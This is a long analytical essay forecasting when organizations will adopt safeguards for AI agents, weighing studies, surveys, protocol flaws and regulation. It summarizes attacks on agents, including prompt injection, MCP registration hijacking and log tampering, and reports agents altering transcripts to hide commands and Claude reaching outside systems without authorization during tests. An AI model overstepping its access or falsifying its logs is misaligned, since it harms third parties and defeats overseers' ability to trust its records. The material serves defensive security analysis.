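A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files, network connections and credentials that someone has explicitly allowed. If an agent inside a sandbox tries to delete a database outside it, the command fails because the agent can't reach the database.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested this and related protections on four popular open-source agents. These agents run on the user's own machine, can work with email, files and calendars, and accept add-ons written by strangers. The best known, OpenClaw, was released in November 2025 and had more than 100 publicly listed security flaws by May 2026.

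The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine, used the recommended settings wherever they could, and tried 16 attacks, resetting the machine after each one. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The totals below leave out attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 |
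| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox, with network restrictions | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a main goal | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Very small core program | 7 of 15 |

Sandboxes were effective against the attacks they should stop. All five of these attacks worked on OpenClaw, one each on NemoClaw and IronClaw, and none on Nanobot. The failures on NemoClaw and IronClaw came from small mistakes. But a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate its users from each other, and on all four agents an attacker could read another user's conversations. An attacker could also make all four send messages to strangers.

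The totals are not a sound basis for ranking the agents, since some attacks do far more damage than others. The study also left out coding agents, whose makers control the agents' surroundings more tightly. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with models from Google and OpenAI, most still worked, so the weaknesses seem to come more from the agents' design than from the choice of model.

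Even experts make mistakes setting up isolation. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the software store they shared was not designed to keep its users apart. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

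Sandboxing software is older than agents, and NemoClaw has packaged it for them since March 2026, so this safeguard is available. No good figure exists for how many organizations sandbox their agents.

### Least privilege

Organizations often give agents more access than least privilege allows. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only the meetings of the person asking. Organizations also need to check permissions after launch, as the agency's example of the purchasing agent shows.

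Organizations can already apply least privilege with their existing account settings. But it is hard to decide which permissions an agent needs, because it chooses its steps as it works, and a missing permission will stop it halfway through a job. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

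Survey figures support him. Mascellino reports that 94% of the 202 technology and security leaders in EMA's survey were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege. About a third (34.2%) checked an agent's authorization at the moment it acted.

In the October survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Zorz covered, respondents named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter named defining exactly what an agent may do, fewer than named any other control. Some of the others may also do this but consider it their third or fourth control, so the share that does it is probably higher than a quarter.

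Many agents also have enough access to do serious harm. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope published, found that 40% of organizations had agents that could make changes in email, 25% in code repositories and 8% in the systems that control who may log in.

### Agent identity

An agent that logs in as an employee can do whatever the employee can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. An agent with its own identity is easier to limit, monitor and switch off. Its credentials must also be hard to steal, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns about organizations that share one permanent key among several agents.

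Agents often connect to outside tools through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without revealing a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added it as an option in March 2025. In outline, it works like this:

1. The agent's software registers with the tool's server and gives a return address.
2. The user logs in to the server and approves the connection.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the return address.
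4. The agent's software exchanges the code for a token, which it presents with each later request.

MCP at first relied on automatic registration, in which a server accepts software it has no record of. If the server doesn't check who is registering, an attacker can imitate a trusted application, register the attacker's return address, and persuade a user to approve the connection. The server then sends the authorization code to that address.

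Zhou and colleagues sorted mistakes of this kind into nine types in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues report that the study found a registration flaw in 96.6% of the tested servers that had authorization. The figure doesn't measure break-ins, and it describes tool servers, not the organizations that run agents. Still, it means a company can give every agent its own identity and remain exposed through the tools those agents use.

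According to Bucknall and colleagues, the people who wrote these servers often lacked the expertise to handle registration correctly. In November 2025, MCP adopted a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would keep working.

Identity is the safeguard with the best adoption figure. In EMA's survey, 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% enforced it inconsistently. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true share that enforced the rule consistently could be below half. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports less encouraging results, with fewer than half of roughly 300 security executives able to say confidently where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorized to do. Okta sells identity systems, so it benefits from reporting a problem.

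### Human approval

Many agents can pause before a risky action, such as a payment or a deletion, and wait for a person to approve it. But someone who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading, as can happen with repeated login prompts. Pirch and colleagues point out that malicious add-ons can exploit this.

Organizations seem to be requiring human approval less often. In the October survey, 70% said AI now decides and acts on its own in cases where a person had to agree a year earlier. An organization that stopped reviewing routine refunds but still approves every change to its database could honestly answer yes, so the figure doesn't show that 70% let agents act without limits. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

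Another survey covered 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The types included predictive analytics and older kinds of automation, so the figures are not specific to agents.

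Dropping human approval can be sensible, since nobody can usefully review thousands of actions a day and a strict sandbox may protect better than a tired reviewer. But 62% of respondents in the October survey agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Some of them probably dropped approval without adding another safeguard.

### Logging and shut-off

An agent must not be able to alter the log of its actions or the mechanism that shuts it off. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep their logs in an ordinary file, and that an attacker could tamper with it on three of the four agents. At OpenAI, agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

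Incidents can be missed even when they are logged. When Anthropic first looked for security tests in which Claude had reached the internet, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Few organizations could search on that scale, though most have fewer transcripts to search.

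Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Most organizations are much slower. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Even minutes would have been too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database and backups in nine seconds. A shut-off helps most when damage builds gradually, as it did over several days at Hugging Face.

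Logging is more common than fast containment. In the October survey, 84% of respondents said they knew how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. In EMA's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, so at most 54% could. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but their results were similar. Both results are too close to half to show whether a majority has adequate logs.

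### Training models to resist injection

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or add a filter that screens the material first. Both methods block many attacks, and organizations can use them now. But their published success rates are often too high, because researchers usually test the methods against a fixed list of attacks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) introduced a test in which the attacks adapt to the defence, as a real attacker's would. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Across five models and six sets of tasks, tests with fixed attacks often made defences look significantly better than they were.

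GPT-4o mini is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested more capable models against a group of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for wording that worked. Some attacks succeeded against even the most robust models. More capable models were also better at working together as attackers, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

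A low failure rate isn't enough when attackers can keep trying. Suppose a model resists 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one, but attackers can learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

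Researchers are trying to train models against attackers that learn. In *CoER* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing, so the defender doesn't just practise on a fixed list of attacks. This may well reduce the failure rate further, but it doesn't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and to design the system so that this does little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It is meant for agents that do tasks such as finding a builder's invoice in a user's email and paying it.

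1. One model sees only the user's request, and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the two numbers. It has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the payment, the software checks a fixed rule. For example, the rule might require the user to confirm any account number that came from an email.

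Hidden text in the email can't add a step such as forwarding the whole mailbox, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. The hidden text can still make the second model return the wrong account number, which is why the final rule matters. The design is less suited to requests to do whatever an email says, because the agent can't plan the steps before reading the email.

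Progent, an open-source system, also enforces rules outside the model by checking each action before the agent carries it out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warned in June that nobody yet knew how well such systems would withstand a strong attacker who adapts to them. Earlier defences had looked effective until researchers tested them against attackers of this kind. The paper proposes testing systems like Progent on 629 attack cases, with an attacker who knows the rules and may also try to trick the person who approves exceptions.

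CaMeL is a research prototype, so it doesn't count towards the availability date. According to Pirch and colleagues, there was still no widely adopted way to separate instructions from data in May 2026.

### How many organizations have enough safeguards

An organization usually needs several safeguards at once. A unique identity helps little if the agent can access everything, and a log doesn't stop a deletion. EMA's survey can be used to estimate roughly how many organizations have each of four safeguards: enforced identities (54.5%), least privilege (32.7%), automatic containment within minutes (32.2%) and a complete audit trail (at most 54%).

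The share with all four can't be higher than the lowest figure, 32.2%. If having one safeguard had no connection with having another, the share would be

0.545 × 0.327 × 0.322 × 0.54 ≈ 3%.

Organizations that are careful about one safeguard tend to be careful about others, so the true share with all four is probably between 3% and 32%. On this evidence, majority adoption of all four is still a long way off, although a majority of organizations may already give agents separate identities.

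Cybersecurity Insiders found similarly little enforcement. Only 23% of organizations said they enforced AI security at the point of action, while 31% relied mainly on employees following written policies and 11% had nothing in place. These figures cover all uses of AI, so the figures for agents alone may differ.

Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals, and their survey doesn't obviously promote a product. Zeltser reports that dedicated controls were least common for the software connecting a model to its tools, the data flowing through an agent, and the agent's credentials. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their biggest worries. But a company without a dedicated control may still have some protection, for example if its existing login system covers agents too.

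Zeltser and Yu also asked who was primarily accountable for AI security decisions. It was the head of security at fewer than half of the organizations, and one in eight had not yet decided. The undecided organizations were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls for AI as those where the head of security was accountable, though the undecided group was small.

Nearly all the other figures come from surveys that security companies commissioned or published, including EMA's survey for Cequence Security. Worrying results help these companies sell products, while respondents tend to exaggerate their own defences. These biases work in opposite directions, and no independent testing shows which is larger. The surveys are also too new to have been repeated with the same method, so nobody can fit a growth curve to them yet.

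In a survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, 57% of organizations had no formal governance controls for agents, but 88% expected mature frameworks within three years. That forecast may be too optimistic, as was that of Daniel Kahneman's textbook team, which expected to finish its book in about two years and took eight.

### Standards and official guidance

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By October, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it had supported the request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. These are early steps towards a standard. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has also begun work on standards for agents.

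MCP has become a standard through use. Anthropic handed it to a new industry foundation in December 2025. The MCP specification says users must understand and consent to what their agents do, which leaves most of the safeguarding to users and to the developers of each application. The official directory of MCP servers has put off scanning the servers' code until a later version.

A dispute arose in April 2026 over who should fix a weakness in MCP. OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software passes a command from the agent's settings to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the settings can run any program. One proposed fix was to launch only verified servers, but this would have broken startup for every existing server launched by such a command. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy and that application developers are responsible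 for protecting them.

Official guidance is further along than formal standards. CISA (2026) and five other agencies announced their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May. They advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The agencies acknowledge gaps in the available security tools and immature standards. Until that changes, they recommend planning for unexpected behaviour and "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish.

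Many organizations already seem to be ignoring this advice, since many let agents change email and code. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies don't want to discourage adoption altogether. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organizations to keep exploring AI for cyber defence, while repeating its warnings about agents' access and autonomy.

The 2026 guidance appeared about three years after the recognition date, while NIST's advice on firewalls took six. But in 1994 NIST could recommend a product that companies had been buying for three years. The 2026 guidance recommends a combination of measures, most of them familiar from older systems, for a threat that still has no complete technical solution.

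| Safeguard | Stage reached by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Available; share of organizations unknown | 2 of 15 sandbox attacks worked on three agents with sandboxes, and 5 of 5 on one without |
| Least privilege | Available; about a third of organizations | 32.7% of 202 respondents |
| Agent identity | Available; about half | 54.5% of 202 respondents, but registration flaws in 96.6% of tested MCP servers with authorization |
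| Human approval | Available; use appears to be falling | 70% of 1,100 respondents let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier |
| Logging | Available; about half | 49% of 1,100 respondents can audit every action |
| Fast shut-off | Available; about a third | 32.2% of 202 respondents can contain an agent automatically within minutes |
| Model training and filters | Available, but only partly effective | 28% of adaptive attacks beat a filter that had stopped every fixed one |
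| Separating instructions from data | Research prototypes and open-source tools | Strength against adaptive attackers still uncertain in June 2026 |

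## Reasons to expect agents to be faster or slower

Safeguards that a vendor can switch on for every customer will probably spread faster than the 16-year median for past defences, but there is much less reason to expect this of safeguards that each organization has to fit to its own work. A forecaster can express each argument about agents as a number of years to subtract from the median or add to it. These numbers are judgements, and they should stay small, because the details of a technology are a poor guide to how quickly organizations adopt its defences. The arguments also overlap. For instance, an AI company may change a default because of an incident, and a forecaster who subtracts years for both the incident and the new default has counted one cause twice.

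### A few companies can change the defaults

Many organizations run agents on models from the same few companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, bases its template for a liability law on this concentration. It argues that a few developers control the most powerful models, and that only they have access to the design choices and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

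Control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is also concentrated. Bucknall and colleagues report that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, hold the top seats in the foundation that looks after it. Two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol itself. Bucknall and colleagues object that the wider community can't remove these people, but accept that such concentration might help security, because a few people could impose a protective feature on everyone.

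Past defences spread quickly when someone had that kind of power, as Cloudflare did with post-quantum encryption and Microsoft with multi-factor authentication.

Not every agent is under a vendor's control, though. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, and Pirch and colleagues count more than a million add-ons in the marketplaces for agents of this type. Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off by default because it works only on Linux, and they want the agent to run on Windows and Macs too.

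A vendor also can't know what each customer's agents need. It can make every agent start in a sandbox, keep a log and ask before deleting anything, but it can't decide which contracts a purchasing agent should be able to read. Cloudflare faced a similar limit with post-quantum encryption, which it could turn on for visitors' connections but not on its customers' own servers.

For isolation and logging, the power of defaults justifies taking about five years off the median. For least privilege, one year is enough.

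### Existing tools and faster engineering

Organizations can build most agent safeguards from account settings, sandboxes and logs they already have, so they don't need to wait for a product, as large organizations did for more than two years with firewalls. But HTTPS and multi-factor authentication had two of the longest lags even though companies could buy certificates and code tokens from the start. Already having the tools therefore shortens the lag by a year at most.

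The best evidence on how firms treat an available fix comes from website servers. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked more than 150,000 medium and large American organizations from 2000 to 2018. All of them used Apache, the most popular program for running a website. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine regularly recorded the version of Apache that each site reported, which showed when a firm updated.

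Apache's developers released 115 updates in that period, about one every two months. Nearly 76% of the firms went at least six months without installing updates that fixed severe security flaws. Price can't explain the delays, because the updates were free. In October 2004, almost every server in the sample had a severe flaw that was already public.

The researchers then estimated how different factors changed the chance that a firm that had not yet installed an update would do so in a given period. Firms that used cloud hosting updated sooner, and firms with technically complex sites took longer. News that an update fixed a severe flaw did not prompt firms to install it. Little else that the researchers could observe explained the differences between firms. Some firms had a habit of updating and others didn't, and these habits persisted.

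The 76% can't be converted into an adoption lag, because the study counts a firm as slow if it takes a year to install an update, and a year is very fast compared with how long firms took to adopt firewalls. The version number is also an imperfect sign of whether a flaw has been fixed, since some Linux suppliers fix flaws without changing it. But installing an update is much easier for a firm than deciding what an agent may do, and most firms were slow even to install updates. The result for cloud hosting supports the argument from defaults. The result for complex sites suggests slower adoption, because an agent connected to a dozen internal systems is among the most complex software a firm runs.

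AI may speed up the work of adopting safeguards. An agent could list an organization's systems, draft permission rules and search the logs for trouble, as Claude did when Anthropic reviewed millions of transcripts. Agencies might have adopted zero trust faster if they could have produced their inventories this way. Still, much of the past delay had little to do with engineering. NASA expected to be more than five years late in dropping a rule about changing passwords, and faster programming would not have shortened that delay by much.

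Attackers can use the same help, often sooner than defenders. Schneier's 2012 essay *How Changing Technology Affects Security* gives the example of a bank robber who buys a car to get away in. Before the police can use one, they must agree that they need it, find the budget, choose a model and train the drivers. Schneier allows for exceptions such as fingerprinting, which helped only the police. AI, however, helps both sides. It may shorten the work on safeguards while giving organizations more agents to guard, so its effect is also about a year.

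### Incidents that came early

Early warnings ought to help companies adopt safeguards for agents, because limiting the permissions of three agents is far easier than limiting those of 3,000. Serious incidents with agents came within two years of MCP's release, while many organizations were still running pilots. By contrast, the Morris worm struck in 1988, almost two decades after the internet's predecessor began operating.

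Past warnings have not always led to quick adoption. HTTPS spread within several years of Firesheep and Snowden's disclosures, but by then browsers, certificates and know-how had been around for well over a decade. The 2010 intrusion at Google started a wave of interest in zero trust, which had still not reached majority adoption almost 14 years later. Few people whose Gmail accounts were hijacked turned on a second factor afterward.

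The incidents of 2026 also happened largely at AI companies during tests, so a retailer or a hospital can easily decide that they are irrelevant to its own agents. They will probably mainly affect the companies that set the defaults, and the five years for isolation and logging already include that effect. Beyond that, early incidents are worth one more year.

### Computing history at higher speed

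*Agentic AI Security*, a post on a malware analysis blog, makes the more ambitious claim that agents will repeat the whole history of computer security, only faster. It compares today's agents to early Intel chips in Real Mode, where programs, their data and the system's most sensitive tables share one memory, and any program can overwrite any part of it. Prompt injection works for a similar reason, since the model receives commands and data in one stream. The post compares today's filters to the pattern matching that antivirus programs relied on before chips and operating systems separated programs from one another.

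The post also predicts a counterpart to the Morris worm that spreads as a prompt instead of a program. Agents already trust one another's messages, connect to many services and can run commands. According to the post, the missing condition is enough connected agents for an attack to keep finding new ones.

Bucknall and colleagues supply a number that can test the idea of compression. A researcher counted more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. That is

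240 months ÷ 15 months = 16 times as fast.

Defences have not sped up by the same factor as the spread of the technology. If they had, the 16-year median would have shrunk to one year. Counting from MCP's release in November 2024, half of organizations would have had safeguards by late 2025, but fewer than half did.

Real Mode itself is not an encouraging precedent. In 1982 Intel sold a chip that could keep programs apart, but home versions of Windows enforced the separation only loosely until Windows XP in 2001. The comparison helps us guess which attacks and remedies will come next, but it gives no reason to change the date.

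### Fast growth and locked-in weaknesses

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that rapid growth makes security harder to add, and that agent protocols could therefore be fixed as slowly as the internet's were.

They start by arguing that agent protocols, like internet protocols, become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. TCP/IP, the internet's basic rules, let computers of different makes exchange data, much as MCP lets agents use different tools. Nobody has to use MCP, but an agent that doesn't support it loses access to thousands of tools.

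The internet's designers worked in a small, trusting community and saw little need for security. When that changed, engineers had to add protection to systems that millions of people were already using. Bucknall and colleagues divide the difficulties into practical and economic ones. The practical difficulties include the extra computing required, the risk of interrupting a service, and the need to keep working with old equipment. The economic ones arise when a fix is affordable but nobody gains much by going first. Buyers may also treat the price of the insecure version as normal and refuse to pay more, even if they would have paid the higher price had there been no cheaper version.

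IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, shows how incompatibility can slow adoption, although it concerns capacity more than security. It became a standard in 1998 because the old system had too few addresses. The two systems don't work together directly, so early adopters had to run both and gained little. After 28 years, IPv6 serves only about half of internet users.

Bucknall and colleagues see the same pressures in MCP, where a flawed registration method has already been kept in use so that existing programs continue to work. Each new server makes such changes harder, so they are easiest to make early. Bucknall and colleagues suggest treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face.

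The paper does not "empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP". It argues only that the conditions for one are present, and calls for studies to measure it. It also lists differences between the histories of the internet and agent protocols. The internet was built over decades with public money, whereas companies built agent protocols in months, and the users of those protocols are still mostly technical people. A few companies can also change MCP much faster than anyone could change the internet, which makes the comparison a weaker guide to how quickly agent safeguards will be adopted.

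### Treating the agent as an untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* offers a more hopeful comparison. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user opens a malicious attachment, so it never relies on the user's good judgement. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as the untrusted user and its tools as the requests that a user's programs may make. The software around the model then decides which requests to allow.

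Developers can then draw on decades of work on operating systems. Phone apps must ask for access to the camera or the contacts, and an agent's add-ons could declare what access they need in the same way, so that a weather add-on couldn't read email. Firewalls already limit which addresses a program can contact, and the same rules could cover an agent's web requests and messages. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, only NemoClaw applied such limits to all of its connections.

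Other protections need more adaptation. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but all four agents kept the results of every tool in one shared context, where a malicious result could influence the next step. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents could feasibly run each tool in a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, but they had not found an agent that did. Modern computers can also mark an area of memory as data so that the processor refuses to run it as a program, but language models have no reliable equivalent.

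The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different parts of the system. Bucknall and colleagues study the rules that agents share with everyone else's tools, while Pirch and colleagues study the machine that runs the agent, which its owner can secure without anybody's permission. A company that puts its agents in a sandbox gets the full benefit even if no other company does, as with firewalls. But if it wants every outside tool to check its agents' identity properly, it depends on thousands of developers, as with DNSSEC.

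Lock-in should add two or three years to the adoption of safeguards that rely on the protocol, such as secure registration with outside tools, but should not slow the adoption of sandboxes, internal permissions or logs.

### A missing defence and moving targets

No one can yet buy a dependable defence against prompt injection, so the period from availability to majority adoption has not begun. If one went on sale at the end of 2028 and organizations adopted it as quickly as large companies adopted firewalls, which took 4.7 years from the first product, half would have it in the second half of 2033. At the pace of HTTPS, half would have it in 2051. Pirch and colleagues doubt that models will become resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future, so even the 2028 starting date is optimistic.

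The lack of a complete defence against injection rules out any forecast that agents will resist it soon. It matters much less for a forecast about safeguards that limit the damage, because those work even if the model has been fooled. Some buyers may wait for a complete solution, but governments have published guidance telling them to contain agents now, so the missing defence adds no years to the forecast for containment.

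Models also change every few months. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with fraud against people, whose weaknesses stay much the same, so anti-phishing training remains useful for years. A new model may have weaknesses that nobody tested for, although it may also resist attacks that worked on the old one. An organization that has tested its safeguards may therefore no longer know how well they work after its vendor updates the model.

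The surrounding software is just as unsettled. Researchers used to assume that agents would reach their tools almost entirely through MCP, which would have given organizations one place to enforce their rules. Pirch and colleagues note that newer agents increasingly connect to tools directly, which reopens the problem of where to enforce those rules. Because the majority date requires that adoption not fall back below half, this instability adds a year to the estimate.

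### Safeguards that get in the way

Companies buy agents to work without supervision, so a safeguard that keeps interrupting the work removes part of what they paid for. Phone users often grant apps more access than the apps need, and Pirch and colleagues expect people to do the same with agents. Many organizations have already dropped human approval for some decisions.

But limiting what an agent can reach may let its owner give it more freedom within that limit. If an agent works on a copy of the database, its owner can let it run all night, because the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Vendors have also overestimated customers' resistance, as teams at Microsoft did when the company made security information compulsory for consumer accounts.

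Human approval and least privilege can halt an agent halfway through a task. This conflict with autonomy is a reason to expect their adoption to take about two years longer, but not a reason to expect slow adoption of sandboxes and logs.

Agents that exceed their instructions raise a different difficulty, because none of the four histories includes a defence against a tool that does more than it was told to. The closest precedent is probably the controls companies place on employees, such as requiring one person to enter a payment and another to approve it. Companies already accept such rules for staff and may extend them to agents quickly, or they may keep treating agents as software, which normally needs no supervisor. No past case shows which is more likely, so forecasters should widen their range at both ends without moving the middle. Most organizations won't need separate safeguards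 for this problem, because a sandbox or restricted credential protects against both hijacked agents and those that exceed their instructions.

### Vendors, buyers and insurers

Bucknall and colleagues propose three ways to speed up adoption, modelled on the history of HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. The official software kits for MCP could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could refuse to use uncertified servers for critical work. Bucknall and colleagues add that none of this helps until the protocol defines the relevant security feature, and it doesn't yet define many important ones.

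Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to deadlines with the US government, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 6 December 2026). Each company is to hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They cover the developers' own practices, so they will reach other organizations only if the companies build the same controls into their products.

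A large customer that makes a sandbox or a complete log a condition of purchase can get a vendor to act faster than most laws can. Other buyers may then get the feature too. When buyers set rules for their suppliers' conduct instead, the effect is narrower, as it was with the card companies' HTTPS rule for shops.

Insurers can apply similar pressure. In the early 2020s, many cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, and some refused to cover those that didn't. Fewer than half of British businesses required it even in late 2025, so the effect on small firms was limited at best. For agents, insurers also have few past claims to show which safeguards reduce losses. An insurer that can't price the risk may exclude it from the policy, and customers without agent cover can't get a lower premium for it by adopting safeguards.

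All of these pressures would be stronger if losses fell on whoever could prevent them. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use contracts with business customers to disclaim liability and shift it to those customers. That gives customers a reason to contain their agents, but gives developers less reason to improve the defaults they control.

### Bills in the United States

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires safeguards for agents. Congress has drafted legislation quickly but has been slow to vote on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, and its central part became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a tiered system of outside audits, incident reports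 and risk plans for large developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals as the current frontrunners. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

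| Proposal | Main requirement | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's bill; Obernolte not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff's bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and binding safety standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

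The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on agents because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That would give developers good reason to ship agents with a sandbox and a log already switched on. The Act's sponsors published only an outline on 19 November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be about the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027.

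Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their win improves the prospects for regulation, but the president might not sign it.

Even if a law passes, it may not apply to the organizations in this forecast. The law firm McGuireWoods told clients in June (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026) that the draft was aimed mainly at developers of the most advanced models, and that its requirements for those developers would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations. The three current proposals also focus on developers. Testing a model before its release may reveal that it tends to overstep, but won't prevent a customer from giving the model access to backups.

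### The European Union's rules

The European Union already has an AI law, the AI Act, but has postponed the parts most likely to affect organizations that use agents. Rules for a list of high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, so it will have taken about seven years to come fully into effect.

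Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked the standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. That suggests another delay is possible, although Raposo thinks the law already demands too much of high-risk systems.

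The EU's AI Act regulates agents according to what they are used for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays invoices probably would not. Some organizations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before they start using it, and the Commission is still collecting comments on the form for these assessments. An assessment may lead an organization to add safeguards, but completing the form doesn't itself limit what an agent can do.

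Enforcement against AI companies has begun. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, how Europe was affected, and what they changed afterwards. Campaigners want the Commission to check companies' claims independently and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. When the AI Act's advisory forum met on 16 November, its members were still discussing whether to include agents among their topics.

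European or American laws could shorten the median by a year, mostly by leading developers to ship safer defaults. A larger reduction would require a law that binds the organizations running the agents and includes a deadline, a way to check compliance and a penalty. Europe's payment rules had all of these, but adoption of two-factor checks on online card payments still took five to seven years.

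## A dated forecast and the signs that should change it

No existing or foreseeable law sets a deadline for organizations to contain their agents, so this forecast rests on how quickly past security changes were adopted and on what vendors might do. By about the end of 2029, the main agent products will probably ship with isolation, least privilege and logging turned on. Half of the large organizations that run agents will probably enforce all three by about 2034. A dependable defence against prompt injection probably won't be in majority use until about 2041, and it may never be.

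### The three questions

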